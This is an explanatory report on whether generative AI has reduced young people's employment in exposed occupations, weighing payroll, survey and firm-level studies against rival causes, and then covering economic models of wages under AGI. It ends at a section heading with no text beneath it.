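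The age pattern may arise because AI can replace codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they pick up on the job. A new accountant knows the rules on depreciation, while an experienced one also knows which client tends to bend them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored occupations on both kinds of knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The first result is weak evidence because the codified knowledge score depends heavily on how much schooling a job requires, and the result is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation.

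The declines also vary by sex and region. Women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age, and young women's employment in the sample fell more steeply than young men's. Among young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment fell by about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South.

### Where the 13% and 16% figures came from

The first version of the paper gave a headline relative decline of 13%, using data up to July 2025, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's November 2025 version gave 16%, using data up to September. These figures and the current 19% are based on two different measures, so together they don't show a steady worsening.

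The 13% and 16% come from a model that adjusts for whatever happens to each firm as a whole, so they reflect only differences between groups of workers within the same firm. Suppose a software company with mostly exposed staff loses a big customer and cuts every group of workers by a tenth. A simple count would show a fall in exposed employment, but the model would show no effect because exposed and unexposed workers fared equally badly.

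The 19% is the simple count. On that measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer this measure because it involves no modelling choices, though it does less to rule out causes other than AI. Since they improved their data processing, the firm-adjusted estimates have mostly pointed in the same direction but have depended more on the details of the method.

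### Fewer ways in

By June 2026, nearly everyone who had been 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26. The 11% decline is therefore a difference between two groups made up of almost entirely different people, and it could happen without any young worker losing a job. Suppose a firm has 100 young programmers, and each year 30 of them leave or turn 26 and it hires 30 more. If the number who leave or turn 26 falls to 28 but hiring falls to 24, the firm ends the year with 96 young programmers.

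Payroll data show that hiring and departures have both slowed since 2022 across all ages and levels of exposure. Among young people, departures slowed at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones, but a gap opened between the two in hiring.

Lee Tucker, an economist at the Census Bureau, found much the same in a different dataset, government records that link workers to employers (*You're (not) Hired*, 2026). Tucker compared industries within each state instead of occupations, so a programmer at a hospital counts as a hospital worker. In the most exposed fifth of these state-industry groups, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, after statistical adjustments, while it held steady in less exposed industries. It fell mainly because hiring began to drop almost immediately after the release. Exposure is linked to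 weaker hiring in most sectors of the economy, so software companies alone can't account for the pattern.

Tucker also found that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025. That rate is the number of hires divided by the number of workers, so it can recover even if the number of hires doesn't. An industry that employs 1,000 young people and hires 200 a quarter has a rate of 20%. If it shrinks to 880 young workers and hires 176 a quarter, the rate is still 20%, but the industry is hiring 24 fewer young people each quarter.

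Another approach is to look at firms that have adopted AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used résumés to track junior and senior staff, and their May 2026 version covers 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. In a summary of the study, they report that junior employment falls sharply after a firm adopts AI. This approach addresses the question more directly than comparing occupations does. But firms choose when to adopt, and a firm already planning to employ fewer juniors has more reason to recruit an AI specialist.

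The household survey also suggests that layoffs are not the main problem. In the Cleveland Fed's November 2026 analysis, Kaymak found that workers from exposed occupations were taking longer to find jobs but were not losing them any faster.

That analysis misses much of what happens to first-time jobseekers, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Dallas Fed study, covers more of them by examining how people enter employment. It found that young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen mainly because fewer were moving straight into work from outside the labour force, as students do when they have a job waiting at graduation. Layoffs and slow job-finding among the unemployed mattered less.

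Two other sources suggest that the effects extend beyond beginners. In a Richmond Fed analysis, *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) found that job-finding had slowed most among people with stable work histories in highly exposed occupations. This group is small, though, and less exposed workers account for about half of the overall slowdown since mid-2023. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), counts new claims for unemployment benefits, which mostly come from people who have just lost a job. Up to May 2026, it found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations, but claims from college-educated workers in those occupations had risen after ChatGPT's release and stayed high. Some exposed workers may therefore be losing their jobs, at least in California, which has an unusually large technology industry.

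### What graduates do instead

Payroll studies can show that fewer young people work as programmers, but not what the others are doing instead. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) follows graduates into whatever work they find. Like Tucker's own study, it relies on administrative records, so the two are not fully independent.

They score each college major by the jobs its recent graduates used to enter. For example, if 70% of a major's graduates went into jobs with an exposure of 0.6 and 30% into jobs with an exposure of 0.2, then

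exposure of the major = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48

*A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (Hill, 2026) describes an analysis that sorts majors into tenths by their exposure to AI and compares successive graduating classes. The exposure scores are fixed using data from before ChatGPT, so a computer science graduate who ends up working in a café still counts as a graduate of an exposed major. Computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering are among the most exposed majors, while nursing and education are among the least.

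For the most exposed tenth of majors, the share of graduates with any job in the quarter after graduation fell by five percentage points after ChatGPT's release, and initial earnings fell by 13%. That is about as much as graduates lose by entering the job market in a severe recession. Other exposed majors had smaller declines in employment. As Hill points out, the most exposed majors' earnings had already begun to weaken before ChatGPT, so AI can't be responsible for all of the decline.

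Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports that about half of the drop in earnings came from lower pay within the industries that hired these graduates. The rest came from more of them working in lower-paid industries such as restaurants and retail. The losses shrink as graduates gain experience, and recent classes change jobs more often, which suggests that some take a poor job at first and later move to a better one. But the most exposed graduates had not fully caught up by the end of the data.

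A 13% fall in earnings and the payroll study's sixth fact, that pay has hardly changed, can both be true. The study finds no clear relationship between exposure and young people's starting pay, but its comparison covers only people who got an exposed job, so it leaves out someone who wanted to be a programmer and became a waiter. It also uses base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares, and these can be a large part of pay in well-paid exposed jobs. A graduate can also earn less within the same industry by taking a different role, such as answering support calls at a software company instead of writing its software.

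### Graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026

If AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether, their unemployment rate should have risen. The summer of 2026 was a good time to check, because AI use at work had become widespread and a new class was entering the job market. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. They compared June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years, because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

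They found that unemployment among young graduates did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Counting "sidelined" graduates, who want a job but aren't actively looking, adds nearly two points to the unemployment rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment in 2026, which some business leaders had predicted. It is weaker evidence against a slow decline that started earlier. Tucker found that hiring fell soon after ChatGPT's release, so any harm to the classes of 2023 to 2025 is already part of Fairlie and Wu's baseline. Unemployment among new graduates had already risen before the summer began. SIEPR puts it at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, and *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors* (Gioino 2026) gives the same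 figure for the second quarter.

Grouping all graduates together also makes any harm to the most exposed harder to detect. If the most exposed majors produce a tenth of graduates, a five-percentage-point fall in their employment rate would raise the overall graduate unemployment rate by only about half a point, even if everyone affected looked for work. Massenkoff and McCrory could reliably detect only differences of about one point or more in the same survey, even though they studied a much larger group.

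The comparison with young people without degrees has another weakness. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years for both young graduates and young non-graduates, and takes this as a sign that AI is probably not to blame. A general slowdown in hiring is the simplest explanation, but the two rates could also rise together if graduates who can't find office jobs take jobs in shops and restaurants and push some non-graduates out of work.

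Neither the graduate unemployment rate nor the payroll count measures how many graduates have jobs that don't need a degree. Gioino cites a New York Fed estimate that 42% of recent graduates did in the second quarter of 2026. Most of this can't be blamed on AI. Gioino also cites an analysis that found 45% of graduates were still in such jobs ten years after leaving college, and those graduates started work well before ChatGPT.

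### How the findings can all be right

Suppose employers cut back on hiring new programmers. The table uses made-up numbers to show what happens to 100 computer science graduates from a class before the cutback and 100 from a class after it.

| | Monthly pay | Earlier class | Later class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working as programmers | $6,000 | 80 | 65 |
| Working in shops and restaurants | $3,000 | 15 | 28 |
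| Looking for work | None | 5 | 7 |

A payroll study would show a 19% fall in the number of young programmers. A study that follows graduates would show their employment falling by two percentage points and the average pay of those in work falling by 8%. A household survey would show their unemployment rate rising from 5% to 7%, or staying at 5% if the two extra jobless graduates went back to college instead of looking for work. Unemployment-insurance claims would not change, because nobody lost a job.

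The real studies differ in much the same way, and they also use different age groups, periods and definitions of exposure. The 19% in the payroll data, the 12% in Tucker's industries and the 13% fall in graduates' earnings therefore measure different things. The findings are most consistent on hiring. Several American sources show fewer young people getting into exposed work, with little sign that layoffs are the main cause.

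The number of young people in exposed jobs will soon become harder to interpret, because students have started to react. Gioino reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer science fell by 8.4% in the year to spring 2026. Once those smaller classes graduate, there will be fewer young programmers even if employers want as many as before.

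## How much of the gap did AI cause?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of AI's share of the decline in young people's employment in exposed jobs. Other causes probably explain much of the decline in 2022 and 2023, while the case that AI contributed is stronger for the years since. The main rival explanations are a correction after the pandemic hiring boom, higher interest rates, remote work and disrupted education. Each implies when the decline should have started and which jobs it should have affected.

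### A decline that began before ChatGPT

If AI caused the decline, employers should have cut back only once they could use it or saw it coming. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) found that US job postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year, but ChatGPT did not come out until the end of November. Almost half of the fall in young people's employment in software engineering and customer service had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT with the data protection that large companies require. Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, also doubt that firms could have reacted so quickly.

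Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, reached a similar conclusion from unemployment-insurance records. They estimated the risk that a worker in each of 22 occupational groups was claiming benefits in a given month. This risk is normally much lower in exposed groups than in others. The difference began to shrink in early 2022, and the risk in exposed groups levelled off after ChatGPT's release instead of rising faster.

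Benefit claims leave out most first-time jobseekers, so Frank and colleagues also studied the LinkedIn profiles of 10.6 million people. Graduates from 2021 onward entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes, and the difference appeared before late 2022.

A general hiring slowdown can look like a problem specific to young workers. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If it hires nobody for a year and lays nobody off, the 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter, because its oldest members turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. If hiring slowed most in exposed occupations, this alone would produce a gap among the young. Adverts for junior and senior jobs would also fall together, as Iscenko and Curto Millet found in data up to August 2025.

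Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose payroll study is the main evidence for the gap, accept that exposed occupations were already losing ground before ChatGPT, but reply that the decline is much larger than a correction would produce. The table shows young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth.

| Date | Relative employment compared with 2018–2019 |
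|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | +13 points |
| November 2022 | About 0 |
| June 2026 | −17 points |

About 13 points of the 30-point fall from the peak reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 took exposed jobs below their pre-boom position. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the fall should have stopped in late 2022 if the end of the boom fully explained it, but it continued for more than three years.

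This is a good argument against a simple return to normal, but a weaker one against a lasting drop in hiring that began in 2022. Suppose employers hire 100 people aged 22 every year and nobody leaves before turning 26, so the 22–25 group has 400 members. If hiring drops to 82 a year and stays there, the group shrinks to 382 after one year, 364 after two and 328 after four. A single lasting drop in hiring therefore produces a gap that widens for four years, and most of the period since ChatGPT's release falls within those four years. This explanation would still have to include a reason why hiring stayed low after interest rates had started to fall, and it would be less plausible if the gap kept widening well beyond four years.

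In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the payroll researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen concede that factors other than AI probably caused at least part of the decline before 2024. When they compare groups of workers within the same firm, the decline becomes significant only in 2024. That start date fits the speed at which firms adopted AI much better than the month of ChatGPT's release does.

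### Interest rates, remote work and education

Researchers test many rival explanations by adding controls, which means comparing occupations that differ in AI exposure but are alike in another respect. For example, if remote work explained the gap, exposed and unexposed occupations where remote work is equally common should have fared equally well. The table shows how controls change the payroll estimate for 22- to 25-year-olds.

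| Held constant | Most exposed fifth relative to least exposed fifth | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work in job adverts | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17 points | −25 to −9 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| Interest rates, remote work in adverts and degrees | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

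The case for interest rates rests mainly on timing. The US central bank raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Postings for exposed occupations started falling just as the increases began. Iscenko and Curto Millet also note that about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. They consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty. Postings for exposed occupations fell more than others in early 2020 too, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

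Frank and colleagues tested the idea by letting the effect of interest rates on unemployment risk vary with an occupation's exposure to AI. Without this adjustment, risk in exposed occupations seems to rise substantially after ChatGPT's release, but with it the additional rise is no longer statistically significant. However, interest rates were low for most of the years before ChatGPT and high for most of the time since, so the data provide little basis for separating the effects of interest rates and AI. The data also end in October 2025 and cover broad occupational groups, which could hide a problem confined to beginners.

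Controlling for interest rates leaves the payroll estimate at 18 points. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction jobs, tend to be among the least exposed to AI, so higher rates should if anything have narrowed the gap. Tucker, the Census Bureau economist, also found that interest rates explained little of the gap in government records.

However, the payroll test relies on estimates of how sensitive industries were to interest-rate changes before 2020, which mostly reflect industries that produce goods. It may miss how higher rates hurt software companies that depended on cheap funding, and it doesn't distinguish young workers from old. A better test is to leave out the technology industry. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude computer occupations, the gap barely changes, and when they exclude technology firms, it is only slightly smaller. These results also count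 against blaming a 2022 tax change that stopped companies from immediately deducting the cost of software development. They don't rule out that interest rates affected banks, consultancies and other office employers.

Remote work could hurt beginners. They learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues, so they are less useful to a firm whose staff work from home. Many jobs exposed to AI are easy to do remotely, so a shift towards remote work could look like an effect of AI. The economists Lambert and Schindler found support for this in online professional profiles and job postings. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports that in some settings the apparent effect of AI is considerably weaker after accounting for remote work.

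Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, using the same measure of remote work, but could not reproduce that result. In their payroll data, greater exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. One possible reason is that the two teams define "junior" differently. Lambert and Schindler use the seniority of the role, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the worker's age, so a 45-year-old who retrains as a programmer could be junior in one dataset but not in the other. The samples also differ, and nobody has established which difference matters.

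Remote work can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home. Some of these jobs, such as bank teller, receptionist and file clerk, are relatively exposed to AI. The two causes may be linked, since earlier research suggests that firms that took up remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later.

Controlling for the share of workers with degrees makes the biggest difference. It halves the estimate, from 18 points to nine, which is only weakly distinguishable from zero. In the sample of firms with records since 2021, the same control lowers the estimate from 19 points to six.

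Whether to control for education depends on why it matters. If the pandemic disrupted students' learning and employers responded by hiring fewer recent graduates, education is a confounder, meaning a separate cause that is correlated with AI exposure. Nine points would then be the better estimate. But if AI is replacing the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a job, education is part of how AI affects employment, and controlling for it removes some of that effect from the estimate.

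The payroll data don't decisively support either reading. In occupations where over 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment has fallen by similar amounts in more and less exposed jobs, which suggests a problem for graduates generally. In occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment has fallen in the most exposed jobs and grown in the least exposed ones. Worse university education can't explain that difference. The statistical adjustment is also fragile because there are few similar occupations to compare. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has a workforce with more than 35% graduates.

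The best argument for some effect of AI is that the declines are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, and are smaller for older workers. Higher interest rates or more remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) looked for the difference between automating and complementary use in a second dataset, the main US household survey. The estimate pointed in the same direction but was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

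### A smaller gap in national surveys

The payroll sample consists of surviving firms that use one company's services, so its gap might not reflect the whole country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked it against the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey. In the payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13.2 points relative to the least exposed fifth from 2022 to 2024, compared with only 2.2 points in the survey, with a confidence interval from −5.5 to +1.1.

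| Sector | Gap in payroll data | Gap in national survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |
| All sectors | −13 points | −2 points |

The sources give similar results for the office-based industries in the first row. They differ most for schools, hospitals and government, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in unexposed ones. Part of the discrepancy may come from the survey, because the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration, which affected the 2024 population totals. Counting respondents without adjusting for population raises the national gap from 2.2 points to 4.7, still far below the payroll figure.

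Young people may also have moved to employers outside the payroll sample, which includes few small firms. If a large bank hires ten fewer analysts and start-ups hire ten more, the payroll gap widens even though no jobs have disappeared. Multiplying the payroll gap by the number of young workers in the country would therefore probably overstate the number of jobs lost.

More recent survey data show a larger gap. Meng and Chen compared 22- to 25-year-olds with 30- to 49-year-olds in the monthly household survey. Between November 2022 and June 2025, young people's employment in exposed occupations was about 2% lower than before, relative to other occupations and to older workers. Between July 2025 and September 2026, it was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from roughly 2% to 21%. That timing fits the spread of more capable AI better than the interest-rate rises of 2022. But when Meng and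 Chen gave each combination of occupation and state equal weight instead of combining national totals, the 12% drop shrank to 2% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The larger gap may therefore depend on a few large occupations.

### Similar gaps after earlier recessions

If generative AI is the only thing that could produce a gap like this, earlier downturns should not show one. Meng and Chen tested this with government records of employment by age and industry. They measured how employment changed around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 in the industries that are now most exposed to AI. The table covers 21 states with records for all three periods, and compares workers aged 22–24 with workers aged 35–44.

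| Change in employment | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Decline specific to young workers in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

For the last row, Meng and Chen compare young workers' employment in exposed industries with their employment in other industries, then remove the equivalent difference among older workers. In the latest period, young workers' employment in exposed industries fell by 20% relative to other industries, while older workers' fell by about 5%. Since 0.80 / 0.95 is 0.84, that leaves a decline of 16%. The figures for the two earlier periods, before generative AI existed, are very close to this, so a gap of this size is not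 a distinctive sign of AI.

The resemblance is only partial, because older workers also lost jobs in exposed industries after the earlier recessions, whereas their employment there has held up since 2022. From 2004 to 2019, the figure in the last row usually lay between −8% and +9% in comparable periods outside the 2007–2009 recession, so the recent decline is unusually large for a period of growing employment. Young workers in these industries have fared worse than they usually do in an expansion, but AI need not be the cause.

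Meng and Chen also tested whether exposure matters once broad sectors are taken into account. They randomly shuffled the exposure labels between industries and counted how often a gap at least as large as the observed one appeared. This happened in about 0.2% of shuffles across the whole economy, but in 12% when they shuffled only between industries in the same sector, such as different kinds of finance. The result is therefore too weak to separate exposure to AI from other troubles in sectors with many exposed jobs.

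### Comparing firms instead of occupations

Another way to isolate AI's effect is to compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, since two firms can employ the same kinds of workers and face the same interest rates. But early adopters tend to be unusual firms.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) shows how misleading a simple comparison can be. It covers 5,414 large firms, some of which bought GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for programmers. After ChatGPT's release, the buyers' hiring of technical workers fell by 10% relative to the other firms, which suggests that AI reduces employment. But the number of technical workers they employed rose by about 7% relative to the other firms, which suggests the opposite. Both results probably occurred because the buyers had hired unusually quickly in 2021. Their hiring then had further to fall, but they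 kept most of those workers.

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) studies multinational companies to reduce this problem. It counts a company as an adopter if its job adverts involve using generative AI, then compares the company's foreign affiliates with similar affiliates of other companies. This helps because a head office's decision to adopt AI depends less on conditions at a foreign affiliate than the affiliate's own decision would. The data include 154 million employment records and 1.25 billion job postings from 41 countries.

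Chandar and Klein Teeselink find that the junior share of the workforce falls at affiliates of adopters, but mainly because the affiliates employ more senior staff. They also find tentative signs that total employment grew modestly. If an office with 40 junior and 60 senior workers hires ten more senior workers, the junior share drops from 40% to 36% even though no junior job is lost. Hosseini and Lichtinger, by contrast, find that junior employment itself fell at American firms that adopted AI. A falling junior share is therefore poor evidence of lost junior jobs unless the study also reports the number of juniors.

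The comparison between affiliates could be misleading if companies that adopt AI are also reorganising in other ways, such as moving experienced work abroad. Job adverts are also an imperfect sign of adoption, since a firm can give its existing staff AI tools without advertising for anyone to use them.

Tsyvinski and three co-authors use share prices to measure which US companies are exposed to AI agents. Their data on agent use come from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to over 400 AI models. For each company they estimate

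share return = α + β × growth in agent use + γ × market return

with weekly data over 26 weeks. Here β measures how strongly the company's shares move with agent use after allowing for the stock market as a whole. If β is 0.01, a week in which agent use grows by 36% goes with an extra return of 0.36%. Companies with a higher β later mention AI agents more often in their official filings, which supports the idea that investors know something about who will use them.

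Tsyvinski and co-authors then compare job postings before and after September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a tool that lets AI agents write and run software. Companies whose β was one standard deviation higher before the release had 4.7% lower growth in postings over the next six months. The difference was 5.1% for non-senior jobs, but 0.5% and not statistically significant for senior jobs. Postings with junior titles did not fall more than the rest. On this evidence, agents are reducing demand for most workers below senior level, rather than for beginners in particular.

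This comparison assumes that companies with high and low β would have posted jobs at similar rates without the release. Their postings did move together beforehand, which supports the assumption. The main weakness is β. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and its recorded agent use fell by almost half between May and June 2025, in the middle of the period used to estimate each company's β. A customer leaving OpenRouter could cause such a drop even if AI use elsewhere stayed the same. Other news that moved the same shares in the same weeks could also affect β, and the method does not explain why young workers were already doing worse before September 2025.

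### What could separate the explanations

Ideally, researchers would give AI to some firms at random and withhold it from others, but few firms would agree to that. The next best option is an event that leads some firms to adopt AI earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Raymond and Dillon used the dates of contract reviews for this purpose.

All the firms in Raymond and Dillon's study already paid for GitHub, a service for storing and managing code. Each had a meeting to review its contract, scheduled before Copilot for businesses went on sale in January 2023. Large companies need approval from legal, security and finance staff to buy new software, and that approval is easier to get when those staff are already meeting. They could therefore compare firms that had reached their review with firms still waiting for theirs.

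A year after the review, firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers per month. If the review affected hiring only by leading firms to adopt Copilot, the whole difference must come from that extra 19%. On the logarithmic scale that Raymond and Dillon use, a 7.6% fall is −0.079, so

effect of adoption = −0.079 / 0.193 = −0.41

which is a fall of about 34% at the firms that adopted because of the review. With quarterly data the estimate is 29%, but its confidence interval runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%. The evidence that hiring fell after reviews is therefore firmer than the estimate of how much adoption reduced it.

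The estimate would be wrong if reviews coincided with general budget cuts. Raymond and Dillon looked for signs of this and found none. Reviews held before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews held afterwards had no effect on the hiring of accountants. The hiring cuts also fell where an AI coding assistant would be expected to cause them. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40% at firms that adopted because of the review, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. These firms did not shed more of their existing technical staff.

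This is the best evidence so far that AI caused part of the gap, at least in programming, and good evidence that it did not cause all of it. At firms that never bought Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimate that the wider economic contraction accounts for at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022.

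A new study could settle more of the question by applying the same method to AI agents, and to accounting, customer service and other work exposed to AI as well as programming. Raymond and Dillon's data end in June 2025, before most firms had agents that could take on whole projects. A sample with about four times as many firms would halve the width of the confidence interval, which would then exclude zero if the central estimate stayed the same.

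It would also need to follow the people who don't get hired. If a bank with an early review turns away a graduate who then joins a smaller firm, the bank's records show a lost job even though total employment hasn't fallen. Government records that include every worker's age, occupation and employer could trace such moves. Researchers could then compare cities where many employers had early reviews with cities where few did, and see whether young people's total employment fell or shifted between firms. Even that comparison would miss hiring that employers everywhere had put off because they expected AI to improve. To find that, researchers would have to ask employers why they left a junior post unfilled, preferably when they made the decision.

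## What happens to wages if AI can do almost all work?

The studies so far concern AI that does a small part of people's work. Some AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task people can. Economists can't measure what AGI would do to wages, so they use models. In these models, wages can rise for years while machines take over more work, then fall steeply. Workers' share of national income can also shrink almost to nothing while their pay stays the same.

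### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, extend the task model that Acemoglu uses to the point where machines can do everything. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do harder ones each year. Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. K and L are the amounts of capital and labour, measured so that one unit of either gets the same amount done in any task that both can do. Workers earn more than machines only if

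K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

If machines can do 80% of tasks, the economy needs more than four units of capital per unit of labour to keep wages above what a machine earns. At 90% it needs more than nine, and at 99% more than 99. With less capital than that, there aren't enough machines for all the work they could do, so people have to do some of it. An extra worker then adds only as much output as an extra machine, and the wage falls to what a machine earns.

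If the amount of capital is fixed, automation first raises wages and then lowers them. One of Korinek and Suh's examples has ten units of capital per unit of labour. When machines can do half of all tasks, the wage is 2.4 times what it would be without automation. It peaks at 6.7 times that level when they can do 83% of tasks, and by 91% it has fallen back to the level without automation.

Investment can prevent the fall if it keeps up. On Korinek and Suh's main assumptions, capital eventually grows by 18% a year, and long-run wage growth depends on how quickly the share of tasks left for people shrinks:

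| Yearly fall in the share of tasks left for people | Yearly wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

The 18% comes from assuming that a dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year in a fully automated economy. If capital could grow by only 6% a year, wages would collapse once the remaining share shrank faster than that.

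The table also assumes that some tasks always remain for people. If machines can eventually do everything, wages collapse no matter how much people invest. When Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the process is complete. When full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. The wage starts at about 1.4 in the model's units, falls by nearly two thirds to 0.5, and stays there while output grows by 18% a year.

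*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out that wages can also fall without full automation. In another of Korinek and Suh's simulations, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

### A ceiling on wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AGI exists and that computing power keeps growing without limit. Some work, such as producing energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Restrepo calls this bottleneck work and shows that AI eventually does all of it, though people may do some of it too. People may keep other work, such as hospitality or crafts, to themselves. In both cases their pay has a ceiling:

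wage ≤ price of computing power × computing power needed to do the worker's job

Suppose AI needs 20 chips running for an hour to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work, and each chip rents for $2 an hour. Nobody will pay the bookkeeper more than $40 an hour. If the rent drops to 50 cents, the most anyone will pay drops to $10. In Restrepo's model, the price of computing power settles above zero because it always has other uses, so wages don't fall to zero either.

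The next table is based on a hypothetical 100 million such workers, who together can do the work of two billion chips. The price of computing power is still $2.

| Chips | Output per hour | Hourly wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | $8 billion | $40 | 50% |
| 18 billion | $40 billion | $40 | 10% |
| 198 billion | $400 billion | $40 | 1% |

The labour share falls to 1% without anyone taking a pay cut, though this could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of those computers. But a job such as bookkeeping may need far less computing power than a whole brain has, and nobody knows how much most jobs need.

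Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer than before AGI, because they could always set up a zone without it and earn what they used to. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall by nearly two thirds. Much of the disagreement arises because Restrepo's pre-AGI economy has no computing power, whereas Korinek and Suh start with machines that can already do 61% of tasks and make workers more valuable. In their model, people without any machines would earn a wage of 0.5, the same as after full automation. A zone without AGI would therefore preserve today's wages only if its members could take today's tractors, offices and power stations with them.

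### Does comparative advantage protect workers?

A common reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, even if AI is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 legal memos or cook ten meals in an hour, and a person can write one memo or cook two meals. The machine gives up ten memos for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a memo. Both sides gain if the person cooks and the machine writes.

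This works well for the cook while machines are scarce. Once there are enough machines to write all the memos and also cook, the cost of running a machine determines the price of a meal. If a machine costs $1 an hour to run, a meal sells for 10 cents and the cook earns 20 cents an hour. Restrepo makes the same point about trade between countries, where a large enough country produces both goods and sets their relative price.

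The cook still has work, and an hour's wage still buys two meals, as many as the cook could have made alone in that time. But the cook also needs land and energy, and the owners of machines want them too. If a data centre would pay $5 a day for the land under the cook's home, the cook has to work 25 hours to pay one day's rent. Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but the cook may still earn too little to live on.

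Workers do much worse in Korinek and Suh's model when it includes a scarce resource, such as land or minerals, that receives a tenth of national income. Even if the share of tasks left for people shrinks by only 1% a year, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years workers earn no more than machines. The wage ends up at the lowest return investors will accept, which is 0.14 on their main assumptions, compared with a wage of 0.5 without the scarce resource.

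Restrepo accepts that scarce resources undermine the argument for a zone without AGI, but he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel say that about 5% of income goes to natural resources, with few signs of a rise, so scarcity may be a distant problem.

### What could keep work for people

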